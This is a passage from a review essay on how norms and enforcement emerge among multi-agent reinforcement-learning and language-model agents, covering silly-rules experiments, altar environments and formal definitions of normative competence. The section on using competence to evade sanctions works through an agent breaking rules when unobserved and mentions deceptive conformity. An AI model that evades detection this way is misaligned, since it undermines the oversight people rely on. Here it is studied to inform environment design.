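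If signalling is only a small burden, staying in the group is worthwhile when more than half of the members are punishers. Members have to estimate this share from the bystanders they meet. Silly rules help because they add interactions without replacing any important ones. If nine in ten interactions concern silly rules, a member sees ten bystanders for every important interaction instead of one.

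Signalling this information reduces a punisher's payoff. With 60% punishers, an important interaction is worth 0.1 to a member on average, because the member is the victim half the time and then expects 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. A punisher that loses 0.02 by signalling in each of ten interactions loses 0.2 in total, so it would do better to leave. If it loses 0.0005 per signal, the total is only 0.005.

The researchers simulated three situations. Members with firm estimates of the share of bystanders that punish started as if they had already seen 50 bystanders, and those with shaky estimates as if they had seen two. Seeing one bystander that doesn't punish lowers an estimate of 60% to 59% if it is firm, and to 40% if it is shaky.

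| Situation | True share of punishers | Members' estimates | Effect of many silly rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable group | 60% | Firm | More groups shrink or collapse, because the rules cost something and teach members little |
| False alarm | 60% | Shaky | More groups survive, if signalling is cheap |
| Real breakdown | 40% | Shaky | Groups break up sooner, if signalling is cheap |

After a false alarm, about 75% of the groups in which nine in ten interactions involved silly rules still existed after 250 time steps, with about 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members even when they survived. Breaking up quickly after a real breakdown is also an advantage, since members then lose more than they gain by staying.

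Each agent in this model is a punisher or a non-punisher from the start and knows all the rules, so none of them learns how to punish. The model therefore shows how silly rules can help agents judge whether enforcement works, but not whether silly rules help them learn to enforce rules.

### Eight foragers and a poisonous berry

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) addresses that question with agents that learn everything by trial and error. Eight agents, drawn from a population of twelve independent learners, forage for 1,000 steps among berries of 24 colours. Each berry is worth 4 points, and there are plenty for everyone. Pink berries are poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent eats one, the berries it eats start to yield 1 point instead of 4. By then it has eaten many other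 berries, so learning which one caused the loss is a hard credit assignment problem.

Agents can zap one another with a beam. When an agent eats a taboo berry, it changes colour in the eyes of the others, although it can't see its own mark. A successful zap removes the mark, and the points depend on whether the target had one:

| Target | Punisher | Target's loss | Effect on the group's total |
|---|---|---|---|
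| Marked | Pays 20 and receives 35, a net gain of 15 | 35 | −20 |
| Unmarked | Pays 20 | 35 | −55 |

The researchers compared five populations with no taboos, 15 with a taboo on the poisonous berry, and 15 with taboos on the poisonous berry and one harmless berry.

Without taboos, agents never learned to avoid the poison. With one or two taboos they did, and after the early stages of training these groups earned more reward than groups without taboos, even after subtracting all the reward lost through punishment. The groups with the pointless second taboo earned the most for part of the training. In a comparison across ten training periods, they were significantly ahead of the groups with one taboo in the fourth, fifth and sixth, but only the differences in the fourth and fifth remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

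The order in which agents learned explains this. They first learned to zap unmarked agents less, since zapping one costs both sides points. Then they became better at catching marked agents, and the number of justified punishments rose. They learned to avoid taboo berries only after that, and punishments fell because there were fewer offenders. Agents can't easily learn that a berry is taboo until others punish reliably. A second taboo produces more offenders early on, which gives agents more practice at punishing. Groups with two taboos ate more taboo berries at first, but later they ate fewer in total than groups with one taboo, even though twice as many kinds were off limits.

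Differences between populations support this explanation. Among the 15 populations with one taboo, those that punished more in early training spent less time poisoned later (correlation −0.79). With two taboos, the correlation was −0.39 and not statistically significant, possibly because all of these populations punished a lot early on. Köster and colleagues also switched off learning and put single agents in a room containing only one berry or one marked agent. Agents trained with two taboos avoided the poisonous berry more and zapped the marked agent sooner.

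*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the study, also found that some populations with one taboo relapsed into zapping unmarked agents, but none with two taboos did. Across variations of the environment, the advantage of the silly rule tended to be larger with more players, more kinds of berry and a longer delay before the poison took effect, though it didn't rise steadily. It was largest with eight players, the number in the main experiment.

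### What the supplied taboos can show

Writing the taboos into the environment made this comparison possible, because nobody could have added exactly one harmless taboo to half of the populations if the agents had invented their own rules. But the design also limits what can be concluded from the results.

Practice with one taboo helps with the other because both offences produce the same mark, so an agent that has learned to chase marked agents doesn't need to know which rule they broke. People who are good at noticing queue-jumpers may be no better than others at noticing tax fraud. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, a study of people, treats it as an open question whether watching others punish some violations teaches people general rules they can apply to new ones.

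Obeying the taboo on the poisonous berry also requires no sacrifice, because the poison harms only the agent that eats it and berries are plentiful. There is no social dilemma, and the taboo just warns agents of a danger to themselves. In the five-harvester orchard, a harvester loses 4 by obeying a rule against overharvesting, unless others punish violations. A silly rule might help there too by giving the harvesters practice at punishing, but the berry experiment doesn't test that.

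Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they supplied both the classification and a "hefty reward" for punishing. Their agents learned to enforce rules because doing so earned them reward, so the experiment has the same limit as the altar world.

### Learning what the group punishes

Vinitsky and colleagues give each agent a second neural network, a classifier, that learns from the public record of punishments, called zaps, to predict whether the group would punish what another agent is doing. An agent receives a bonus for zapping when its classifier predicts that the group would disapprove, and a penalty twice as large for zapping when it doesn't. Agents therefore have a built-in incentive to punish whatever the group punishes, without being given a list of forbidden acts.

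This can turn a small chance difference into a rule. Suppose that early in training, agents happen to zap grey neighbours 3% of the time and red ones 1% of the time. The classifier's training gives zaps and non-zaps equal weight. If there are equal numbers of grey and red neighbours, it will estimate the probability of disapproval at about 60% for grey and 33% for red. Anything from 50% up counts as disapproved, so agents earn a bonus for zapping grey neighbours and pay a penalty for zapping red ones, which makes the difference grow.

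The experiments used two environments. The first is Allelopathic Harvest, a berry-planting game from Melting Pot with red, green and blue berries. Half of the 16 agents prefer red, half prefer green and none prefers blue. An agent takes on the colour of the berry it last planted and may turn grey when it eats, so grey agents are usually free riders. The second is a version of Clean Up with two kinds of pollution, in which apples don't grow if agents clean both kinds equally. In both environments, agents have to agree on what to do and get enough of the group to do it.

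Groups with the classifier coordinated better and earned more than groups without it. They didn't zap less, so the improvement must have come from how they used their zaps. Groups in different runs also settled on different colours as the norm.

The designers still built much of what supports these norms. The classifier takes a single frame as input, so a norm can only concern something visible in that frame. The designers made each agent's recent work visible as a colour. They also chose the penalty for being zapped, made every zap public and stopped the classifier from learning after 50 million steps.

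Vinitsky and colleagues tested some of these choices in the cleaning game. When agents learned only from zaps they saw themselves, groups did worse than with the public record but better than without a classifier. When the classifier kept learning throughout, the group's return rose sharply and then quickly fell. The classifier may forget the norm because it gets no new examples of forbidden behavior once agents stop it, or random zaps against cooperative agents may teach it to classify cooperation as disapproved behavior. The norm in this game arose through learning, but keeping its benefits depended on the designers freezing the classifier.

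### Inferring rules without punishment

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) models how agents learn norms without punishment. The agents assume that everyone follows the same rules and infer those rules from what others do and avoid doing. For example, an agent that sees others keep walking around ripe apples on a neighbour's land infers that there is probably a rule against taking them.

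Each agent starts with a list of 68 possible rules, gives each a probability of 5%, and updates the probabilities using Bayes' theorem. Suppose a detour around the apples is three times as likely if the rule exists as if it doesn't. Five detours raise the probability of the rule to 93%, and a sixth raises it to 97%. In some of the experiments, agents obey every rule that they consider at least 95% likely.

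In one experiment, a newcomer joined three agents that followed five rules, including one that required cleaners to clean the river when it was more than 30% dirty. The newcomer learned most of the rules within 300 steps, while agents that learn norms from zaps need millions of steps. But the newcomer had a complete view of the map, a model of how the world works and a list that included the correct rules, whereas Köster and colleagues' agents had to learn even how to recognise a berry.

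The newcomer also inferred rules that did not exist. By the end it had found 83% of the real rules on average, but only 32% of the rules it believed in were real. One false rule forbade moving when the river was more than 55% dirty. Regular cleaning kept the river from getting that dirty, so the newcomer never saw anyone move in those conditions. It was also unsure about a real rule that farmers must pay cleaners, because farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them.

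Oldenburg and Tan then tested whether rules survive when agents die and inexperienced ones replace them. A rule against picking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the obligations weren't reliably passed on even when agents lived for 600. Each obligation applied to only a few agents, so there was less to observe. Agents also chose a new random set of rules to follow every ten steps, and often abandoned an obligation before fulfilling it.

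In the last experiment, three agents began with no rules in force. Each repeatedly picked a random set of rules to try, favouring those it thought more likely to exist. An agent initially gave each of the 68 rules a 5% probability, so it would start by trying three or four. When the others saw behaviour that resulted from a rule, they became more confident that the rule existed and followed it more often. Within 300 steps, the agents agreed on several rules.

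Many of these rules were silly. In 8 of the 13 runs, agents with the "egalitarian" role had to clean the river when it was more than 30% dirty, which is useful. Just as often, the agents agreed not to move when it was more than 55% dirty. In six runs, they agreed not to move while facing east. (The paper prints these frequencies as 0.61% and 0.46%, but with 13 runs they must mean 61% and 46%.)

The designers built in a motive to obey, although nobody punished violations. An agent loses 1 point, the same amount it earns from an apple, when it breaks a prohibition it is sure of. The list of 68 rules also limits what can emerge, and assuming that everyone shares the same rules makes agreement more likely.

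### Paying for jobs that nobody wants

*The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning* (Yaman, Leibo and colleagues, 2022) studies jobs that a group needs but that earn the worker nothing. In one game, agents on a grid choose at every step whether to be a hunter, forager, cleaner or soldier. Hunting earns the most, up to 6 points, but requires enough hunters nearby. Cleaners and soldiers earn nothing, but protect their neighbours from waste and raids. When agents cared only about their own payoff and had no norm, they all became foragers.

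A norm in this model is a table of transfers between neighbours. With four roles, the table has 16 entries, one for each ordered pair of roles. Each entry sets how much an agent in one role gives to or takes from a neighbour in the other. A program starts with random entries, makes a small change and lets the agents learn their roles under the new table. It keeps the change if the group's average payoff, minus a penalty for each rule in the table, rises.

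For a settlement with both waste and raids, one search produced a table of three rules. Hunters take 2.28 from foragers, give 0.57 to cleaners and give 0.42 to soldiers. A cleaner surrounded by eight hunters could collect 4.56 per step (8 × 0.57) for a job that otherwise earns nothing.

Groups with such tables did better than both selfish agents and agents that valued their neighbours' payoffs. The method was less reliable in another game, about a shared pasture. In one of that game's five settings, only 4 of the 30 searches found rules that sustained the pasture, and in another only 7 did.

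Yaman and colleagues call the sanctions decentralised because neighbours impose them on one another without an official. But every agent uses the same table of payments and can't refuse to pay, and the program scores each table by the whole group's payoff. The program works much like the planner in the AI Economist, which also searched for transfers that improved a measure of welfare. The experiment shows that a few simple payments can support a division of labour, but not that self-interested agents would agree to make them.

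### What would make the norm disappear?

Researchers use the word "emerge" for norms in very different designs. It helps to compare these designs by asking which reward, marker or prior a designer would have to remove for the norm to disappear. The table also includes MARP because Caftory and colleagues write that its norms arise "organically" from local decisions. However, the agents' rewards come from a network trained on scores for the whole group.

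| Design | Part to remove | Likely result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silly rules | The 35 points for zapping a marked agent | Every zap loses 20 points, so agents stop punishing | Agents with neither marks nor this reward cut back on zapping fastest |
| Public sanctions | The bonus and penalty for following the classifier | Agents zap mainly to compete for food | Groups without the classifier's influence coordinated less well |
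| Bayesian rules | The cost of breaking a rule | Agents ignore rules whenever that pays | Oldenburg and Tan didn't test this |
| Division of labour | Compulsory payment | A hunter saves 0.57 by not paying a cleaner | Selfish agents without transfers all became foragers |
| MARP | The learned reward | Agents stop holding back | Agents trained with PPO on their own apples overharvested |

Markers can affect behaviour as much as rewards do. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) analyses how a norm can spread without punishment when agents adopt whichever norm earns them more. Its example is a game of Chicken between two drivers at a crossroads. With the Chicken payoffs from earlier, each driver gets 3 if both stop and 0 if both go. If only one goes, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Without a signal, the drivers can end up each stopping half the time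 and earning 2 on average. A traffic light that always tells one to stop and the other to go raises the average to 2.5, and neither driver gains by disobeying it.

Now suppose each driver has a separate light that is red half the time, independently of the other driver's light. A red light gives no information about what the other driver will do, and following it earns only 2 again. The norm needs no enforcer, but it does need signals correlated between the drivers, which the environment has to supply. The visible colours in Vinitsky and colleagues' environments similarly give agents something shared to base a norm on.

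A norm can be partly emergent even if it depends on a designer's choice, just as human norms depend on things that nobody in the group chose, such as people's capacity for shame. The important question is which part of the norm emerged. The bonus in Vinitsky and colleagues' design isn't tied to a particular colour, so it explains why agents enforce a norm but not why a group settles on red instead of green. In the silly-rules experiment, the designers chose the taboo berries, and the agents learned to enforce the taboos. If runs with different random seeds all produce the same norm, something in the environment or the agents' design probably favours it.

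Language models may already know norms from their training text, and researchers can't simply delete that knowledge. *Reading the Room* (2026) therefore tests models on 48 arbitrary norms that are unlikely to appear in that text.

### When sanctions support a bad norm

An agent in Köster and colleagues' world gains 4 points from eating a taboo berry but loses 35 if another agent punishes it, so it does better to avoid the berry when the chance of punishment is above 4/35, or about 11%. This calculation is the same whether or not the berry is poisonous, so marks and beams could just as easily keep agents away from the most nutritious berry. Yaman and colleagues argue more generally that the right sanctions can push learning in any direction, whether or not the result is good for the group.

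In Vinitsky and colleagues' berry field, some groups settled on blue, the colour no agent prefers. If agents happen to plant blue berries early and punish free riders, the classifier learns to label planting blue as approved, and the group can get stuck on blue. A blue berry is worth 1 to every agent, while a red one is worth 2 to half of them and 1 to the rest, or 1.5 on average. Berries ripen faster when one colour dominates, so a group that plants blue can still look successful compared with a group that has no norm. A designer should therefore also compare an emergent norm with other norms the group could have adopted.

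Vinitsky and colleagues warn that in some games their method might produce only harmful or deeply unfair norms. They consider this an advantage for modelling human society, where such norms exist, but it is a serious problem for anyone deploying the agents. The risk remains without punishment. Oldenburg and Tan's method doesn't use it, yet still produced a rule against moving while facing east. They attribute such rules to the built-in disincentive to break a norm, and expect better ones from agents that choose more strategically which norms to follow.

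Even a harmless norm takes effort to maintain. In the silly-rules experiment, groups with two taboos continued to avoid the poison better, but their lead in total reward didn't last. A designer could try dropping the harmless taboo once agents have learned to punish reliably, though Köster and colleagues did not test this. Agents would no longer spend effort enforcing it, but they might start zapping unmarked agents again. If Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model is right, they would also have fewer chances to notice when enforcement of the important rule had broken down.

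## Should shared rules and ways of enforcing them be a design priority?

In the silly-rules experiment, agents had to infer which berries were taboo from marks and rewards. A designer could instead announce the rule inside the environment. *Altared Environments* tried this and concluded that "normative infrastructures" should be a priority in the next generation of environments. These are the classification institutions that decide which acts are punishable and the practices by which a group enforces those decisions. They should be a priority only if they are worth more than the other things a designer could add.

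### The argument for institutions

Supporters argue that instructions can't prepare an AI agent for every situation, partly because norms change and are often disputed. Suppose a shop's AI agent chooses suppliers by price, quality and reliability. One supplier has just lost a tax case in a lower court. People on social media accuse another of the same offence, but no court has ruled. A local politician wants the shop to drop a third supplier for supporting the politician's opponent. The agent's instructions cover none of this, and adding these three cases would still leave out the ones nobody foresaw. *Altared Environments* adds that AI developers lack the legitimacy to choose norms for everyone else.

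An employee in an unforeseen situation can ask how colleagues, customers or a court would judge each option. Supporters want agents to have a similar ability, which they call normative competence. A normatively competent agent can work out which norms a group enforces and adjust to them. Agents can practise this only in worlds that contain norms, enforcement and authorities to consult, so environment designers would need to include them. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) also calls for normatively competent agents. It suggests that agents could recognise norms by looking for collective behaviour that individual desires don't explain. For example, if everyone in a village likes plums but nobody picks them, a rule probably forbids it.

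The underlying theory explains how order is possible without police. The altar in *Altared Environments* represents an authority in a model from *What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2011), in which ordinary members do all the enforcing. Gold Rush California and medieval Iceland both had legal order without a central enforcer. Members pursue their own interests, and *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) emphasises that the theory doesn't assume they are disposed to obey. They can hurt an offender by criticising it, refusing to trade with it or excluding it from the group.

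As with the watchers in the orchard, such punishment works only if enough members punish the same acts. Suppose an offender can ignore punishment from two neighbours but not three. If each of its four neighbours independently recognises an offence 70% of the time, at least three of them act in 65% of cases. If a clear public ruling raises recognition to 95%, at least three act in 99% of cases. The ruling also changes what neighbours expect of one another. A neighbour that refuses to trade with an offender loses the trade for nothing if nobody else joins in, so it may not act if it is unsure about the others, even when it recognises the offence.

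This explains how members coordinate their punishment, but not why they punish even when doing so leaves them worse off. People may have an innate taste for punishing wrongdoers, or a further norm may require them to punish. Hadfield and Weingast suggest that members punish to show that they still support the order and so keep it from collapsing. The silly-rules model of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues builds on a similar idea. Behavioural scientists have not settled which explanation is right.

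The model also predicts that, because enforcement is voluntary, an authority will succeed only if its rulings are clear, stable, general and impartial. Otherwise, members will stop expecting one another to act on the rulings, and the authority will lose its enforcers. Legal philosophers associate the same qualities with the rule of law, but usually because they consider them just.

### Altared Environments: putting the rule on display

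The altar experiment uses a version of Allelopathic Harvest, in which the group has to agree on a berry colour and get its members to plant. Half of the 16 agents again prefer red berries and the other half green. An agent's colour shows what it last planted, but the agent can turn grey when it eats.

The researchers compared three conditions, with red as the approved colour in the second and third.

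| Condition | Altar | Zapping an agent that planted red | Zapping any other agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free sanctioning | No | Punisher 0, target −10 | Punisher 0, target −10 |
| Hidden rule | No | Punisher −10, target −10 | Punisher +10, target −10 |
| Altar | Yes | Punisher −10, target −10 | Punisher +10, target −10 |

The altar covers three by three squares. When an agent steps on it, the approved colour enters a memory slot that is part of the agent's observations. The agent isn't told what the colour means, so it has to learn that zapping agents of other colours brings a reward.

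All 16 agents trained independently with PPO, in episodes of 2,000 steps. They never settled on a colour under free sanctioning. In the other two conditions, red berries grew to over 95% of the field. The altar group reached each level of uniformity earlier than the hidden-rule group and earned more throughout training. By the 400th round of training, most agents in the altar group had stopped free-riding or planting other colours, while several in the hidden-rule group still did so.

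Both groups learned to avoid zapping agents that had planted red. As training went on, the altar group made more and more justified zaps, while the hidden-rule group largely stopped punishing. The researchers consider continued punishment important because agents may forget to plant once the field is red, and others then need to enforce the rule.

### What the altar experiment shows

The most informative comparison is between the altar and hidden-rule groups, which faced identical payoffs. It suggests that displaying a rule helps agents learn to enforce and obey it. The free-sanctioning group lacked the altar, the reward for justified zaps and the penalty for unjustified ones, and any of these differences could explain its failure. The researchers did not test the case closest to Hadfield and Weingast's model, an altar without rewards for punishers.

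A justified zap earns a net reward of 10, as much as eating five to ten berries. Since even an agent that obeys the rule may turn grey after eating, the rise in justified zaps could partly reflect agents seeking easy targets for the reward. But the reward can't be the whole explanation, because the hidden-rule group could earn it too and still stopped punishing.

The published reward curves include berries eaten and penalties suffered, but leave out what punishers gain or lose. If the altar group makes 100 more justified zaps per episode than the hidden-rule group, those zaps lower its total on the chart by 1,000. They don't change the total reward the agents actually received, because each punisher gains what its target loses. The chart therefore understates the altar group's lead in total reward. But the environment gives each punisher a bonus of 20 from outside the group, and real communities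 seldom have such an outside source of reward. Without the bonus, each punisher would also lose 10, and the 100 extra zaps would lower the group's total by 2,000. Whether the altar group would still be ahead depends on how many more zaps it made.

A more basic problem is that the altar always displayed red. The researchers conjecture that agents learned to connect the altar's colour with the rewards for punishing, but agents can learn that connection only if the colour varies. Because it never did, an agent could learn to "zap anything that isn't red" without looking at the altar. The memory slot does change when an agent visits, so agents could use it to tell that they had been there, but not to find out the rule. If the colour changed between episodes, an agent that ignored the altar would often punish the wrong targets. The researchers list changing norms as future work. They also don't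 say how many times they repeated each condition, so chance differences between training runs could explain part of the result.

An altar is still worth adding, since it takes little programming and is easy to remove. But calling it a priority requires comparing it with the alternatives, and the experiment did not include a contract, a tax on planting the wrong colour or a learned reward such as MARP.

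### Normative Modules: which authority counts?

Real communities often contain several people or bodies that claim authority, and some have no followers. *Normative Modules* tests whether a newcomer can tell which one matters. It is set in Skymeadow, a farming village where each agent chooses among up to five kinds of fruit. At each step, one or more chieftains announce which fruit everyone should pick. The villagers follow fixed rules and criticise anyone who picks the wrong fruit. The newcomer runs on the language model GPT-4 and has instructions to "be a good citizen".

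The "normative module" is an addition to the newcomer's program. Before the newcomer acts, the module uses the language model to predict whether the community would criticise the action and whether each chieftain would. A chieftain whose judgements don't match the community's loses influence. The module does this with the weighted majority algorithm, which gives every chieftain the same weight at first and reduces it after each mistake. For example, if each mistake halves a chieftain's weight and two of three chieftains are wrong three times in a row, their weights fall to 1/8 each while the third stays at 1, so the third holds 80% of the total weight.

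In the first experiment, a single chieftain recommended apples, but the villagers ignored the recommendation and criticised anyone who followed it. The newcomer with the module often picked apples anyway when only one villager was present, but almost never did when there were five. The newcomer without the module kept picking many apples despite the criticism, an understandable mistake given the official recommendation. In the second experiment, several chieftains made competing announcements, and all the villagers followed the same chieftain. The newcomer with the module chose that chieftain's fruit at least 90% of the time in every setting, while the newcomer without it often failed to.

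This experiment covers a case that the altar, which is always right, does not. Here, an official announcement can be worthless, and only the villagers' behaviour shows whether it is. But the villagers are unanimous and never change their minds, and the researchers ran each setting only three times. They told the agents that the village does better when everyone picks the same fruit, but did not build this into the payoffs. Villagers also lose nothing by punishing. The results therefore show that the newcomer fits in better, but they do not show that the village produces more or that anyone would choose to enforce its rules.

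### A formal definition of normative competence

Measuring how well a newcomer fits in requires a standard that works for any set of rules. In March 2026, researchers who favour this approach proposed one that builds on the Markov game and starts with two functions. The classification C labels every action in every state as permissible or impermissible, and the sanctioning scheme σ specifies how each agent responds to a violation it observes. A sanctioning equilibrium is a set of policies, π*, that carries out these sanctions and in which no agent gains by changing only its own policy.

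A newcomer doesn't know C, σ or π*, so it starts with beliefs about them and updates those beliefs as it sees what happens. It is ε-competent if its expected return, averaged over the communities it might join, is within ε of what it would get if it knew the rules from the start. A smaller ε means greater competence.

A second measure, sanction regret, counts how many more punishable acts the newcomer commits than it would under π*. If vₜ is 1 when the newcomer does something punishable at step t and 0 otherwise, and v*ₜ is the same count under π*, then

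SR = E[ Σₜ γᵗ (vₜ − v*ₜ) ]

where γ is the discount factor. The measure includes violations that nobody notices. A low value means that the newcomer complies with the rules, whether or not it would be caught breaking them.

Suppose a newcomer spends ten days in a village with young trees and old trees. Picking from either kind brings 4 points a day, and picking from both brings 8. Half of all villages forbid picking from young trees, the other half forbid picking from old ones, and every offence brings a fine of 10 points. All villagers obey their village's rule, since picking from both kinds would leave them with 8 − 10 = −2 points instead of 4. The table leaves out discounting.

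| How the newcomer learns the rule | Expected total | ε | Sanction regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows it already | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Reads a noticeboard for 1 point | 39 | 1 | 0 |
| Spends the first day watching | 36 | 4 | 0 |
| Picks from one kind and sees what happens | 35 | 5 | 0.5 |

In a village without a noticeboard where newcomers can't watch others, even a perfect learner has to risk a fine, so no newcomer can achieve an ε below 5. Competence therefore depends on the environment as well as the agent. The example also shows when an institution is worth consulting. If a newcomer loses more than 4 points by reading the noticeboard, watching for a day is better. Watching is also better if the newcomer loses only 1 point by reading the noticeboard but it is wrong more than 30% of the time, because each mistake leads to a fine of 10.

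### Model Specification Institutions

The agenda that contains these definitions also proposes noticeboards for the real world, called Model Specification Institutions. Each would convene groups such as citizens' assemblies, expert panels or juries to write and update a community's standards for AI agents. It would publish examples of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour for training, along with reward models based on them. An agent facing an unclear case could also ask for a ruling before acting.

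For instance, an association of retailers could set one up and commit its members' agents to ignoring political pressure when they choose suppliers. The shop's agent would then have a rule for handling the politician's request. If the tax case were still unclear, the agent could send it to a human jury or to a model trained to predict such a jury's decision. Public procedures would determine who serves on the jury, as they do in court, so AI companies would not choose the jurors.

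Simulations could help examine this proposal before anyone builds it. A designer could turn the altar into a service that charges for each ruling, takes several steps to answer and sometimes makes mistakes. An experiment could then measure how much delay or error agents tolerate before they ignore the service.

In 2026, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries drew up a joint list of AI safety research priorities that includes designing institutions for AI agents and mentions Model Specification Institutions by name. The topic comes under societal resilience, next to systems for identifying agents, and is not among the directions that the contributors consider most urgent for AI agents in the economy, such as confining agents to controlled environments and monitoring them while they run. The contributors did not all agree on how to rank the topics. The list supports research on these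 institutions, but it contains no recommendation to include them in simulated worlds.

### Who chooses the rules, and what if they are bad?

Supporters object to AI developers choosing values, yet the developers of the altar world chose red. Someone still has to write the rules when they are moved from the agent to its surroundings. Model Specification Institutions are an attempt to settle who that should be, but somebody would also have to choose their members, under rules that favour some groups over others. North's warning that formal rules usually serve those with the power to make them applies here too.

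Enforcement can also keep a bad rule in place. In some of Vinitsky and colleagues' groups, it kept agents stuck on blue berries. An altar that displayed blue would also push agents toward blue berries.

Supporters reply that a rule announced by an institution is easier to change than a habit spread over 16 agents, because the group can update the announcement and carry on enforcing. Modern legislatures do this routinely, for example when they make seat belts compulsory. Supporters also reply that, in the theory, volunteers can stop enforcing the rulings of an authority they consider unfair. The altar experiment supports neither reply, because its rule never changed and its agents had no reason to withdraw support when the environment rewarded them for punishing whatever the altar's rule prohibited.

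A designer could test both replies by changing the colour during a run and making enforcement voluntary. Letting one agent control the altar and profit from its choice would also help. If the others continue to enforce a rule that benefits only that agent, the second reply looks weak. There is already reason to doubt that reply, because many unjust social orders have lasted for centuries.

### When groups follow different norms

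An altar also helps only if everyone accepts it. Suppose two companies each send a harvesting robot to the same orchard. Under plan A, the first robot earns 4 and the second earns 1. Under plan B, each earns 2. The first company trained its robot to maximise the total, which favours A by 5 to 4. The second trained its robot to help whoever is worse off, which favours B. Both principles are reasonable, and either plan would leave both robots better off than conflict, but if each robot insists on its own plan, neither earns anything.

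In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021) argue that the usual social dilemmas have only one obvious way to cooperate, and so hide cases where agents disagree about which norm to follow. When they paired agents trained on different ideas of fairness, methods that normally produce cooperation failed. They then built "norm-adaptive" agents, which can follow more than one norm depending on how the other agent behaves, and these cooperated significantly more.

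Flexible robots can be exploited, though. If the second robot accepts either plan and the first accepts only A, they always follow A. Each company therefore has a reason to send a robot that accepts only the plan it prefers, but if both companies do this, the robots get nothing. Stastny and colleagues conclude that norm-adaptive agents can't avoid this trade-off between being easy to exploit and failing to cooperate.

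Supporters of classification institutions would add an authority above both groups. The United States Constitution, for example, lets religious groups set many rules for their own members but does not exempt them from laws against child abuse. This resembles Ostrom's principle of nested groups. But the companies would have to agree on the higher authority, and each would prefer one that shares its idea of fairness. Neither the altar world nor Skymeadow contains this problem, since each has a single community with a single accepted rule. The altar world's designers suggest adding institutions that conflict. In environments for agents from different companies, this should take priority over building another world with a single accepted rule.

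### Using competence to evade sanctions

An agent that can predict punishment can also tell when it is likely to escape it. In the village with two kinds of tree, suppose the newcomer can work at night, when the watchers catch only one offence in ten. It can pick from both kinds for 8 points a day and expect to lose 1 in fines, which leaves 70 over ten days, compared with 40 for an obedient newcomer. The villagers' rule was a stable equilibrium while everyone worked by day, but the newcomer can also work at night, which the villagers can't.

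This is why the formal agenda separates competence from compliance. The night worker is very competent but complies badly, since its sanction regret is 10. *Normative Modules* also acknowledges that agents might learn to manipulate institutions for antisocial purposes, and *Reading the Room* warns of deceptive conformity.

*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) raises further doubts about relying on sanctions. Companies may not want to build agents that can lose money or be shut down for breaking the law. Humans may be unable to disable agents more capable than themselves. Even if they can, nobody knows whether the threat would deter an agent whose motives differ from those of people and companies. As an alternative, the paper considers agents that take what legal philosophers call an internal point of view, meaning that they treat the law as a reason to act whether or not a sanction would follow.

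A simulation records every violation, including those at night, so a designer can calculate sanction regret exactly. Outside the simulation, undetected violations are missing from the count. A useful environment would let agents find ways to avoid detection, since an agent's behaviour under perfect enforcement is weak evidence of how it behaves when unobserved. The altar world comes close to perfect enforcement in one respect, because it shows every agent's recent planting as a colour that the agent can't hide.

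### Can an optimiser follow a norm?

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that systems trained to maximise a score can't be governed by norms. In Sarma's account, an agent governed by norms must treat some limits as absolute, so that no gain can outweigh them, and must stop what it is doing when it is about to cross one. Training by human feedback, the method behind most chatbots, combines accuracy, politeness, safety and everything else into a single score. A system that maximises this score can trade any value against any other, and stops only when stopping scores best. Sarma concludes that such a system merely imitates norm-following, and that more training can't change this.

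Part of this is true of agents trained only to maximise reward. They break a rule once the gain exceeds the fine, as the harvesters would if the price of apples rose tenfold.

But Sarma's conclusion doesn't undermine the case for institutions. Hadfield and Weingast assume that agents are self-interested and ask how a group of them can maintain order. A large enough fine makes such agents obey, whether or not their obedience counts as respect for the norm. Sarma's argument is a reason to keep checking that sanctions are large enough.

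The inference from training to behaviour is also questionable. Training uses a single score to adjust a network, but the trained network doesn't have to calculate that score before each action. It could have learned to refuse certain actions however large the reward. Experiments could test this by raising the reward step by step and checking whether the agent still refuses. The charge of imitation has some supporting evidence, however. In *Reading the Room*, language-model agents copied individual members' quirks along with the norm that the group enforced.

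### The theory of appropriateness

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) offers a different account of norms, though Leibo and Hadfield both worked on the silly-rules experiment. It proposes that people mostly act by completing familiar patterns, much as a language model continues a text. They ask what a person like them does in a situation like this, a question that some Concordia agents also use. The paper defines a convention as behaviour that people repeat because of precedent. A norm exists when a convention of approving or disapproving encourages some behaviour, including among strangers.

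Cooperation in such a society doesn't depend on shared goals. Leibo and colleagues argue that societies work despite lasting disagreement because they have ways to prevent and resolve conflicts. Like them, supporters of classification institutions doubt that developers should look for one correct set of values.

The disagreement is about why people obey rules and punish those who break them. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) group Hadfield and Weingast's model with theories in which individuals plan ahead and choose whatever benefits them most. They object that all such theories depend on payoffs the modeller has to supply, and that small changes in those payoffs can reverse the result. In the altar world, for example, a justified zap takes 10 from the punisher's reward and adds 20. If it added only 5, the punisher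 would lose 5 each time, and selfish agents would have no direct reason to enforce the rule.

Pattern completion can explain punishment without assuming that the punisher gains from it. A villager scolds someone for picking from the wrong trees because that is what villagers do when they see it. This is a simple answer to a question Hadfield and Weingast's model leaves open, which is why anyone punishes when doing so leaves them worse off. But the theory assumes people who already have a culture, and Leibo and colleagues accept that it explains less about how culture first arose. It is therefore little help to a designer who wants to see norms emerge among agents that start with no knowledge. They also hold that pattern completion can explain every effect of incentives, which makes it hard to say what result would count against the theory. A designer still needs numbers to work out whether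 a fine of 10 is enough to deter rule-breaking.

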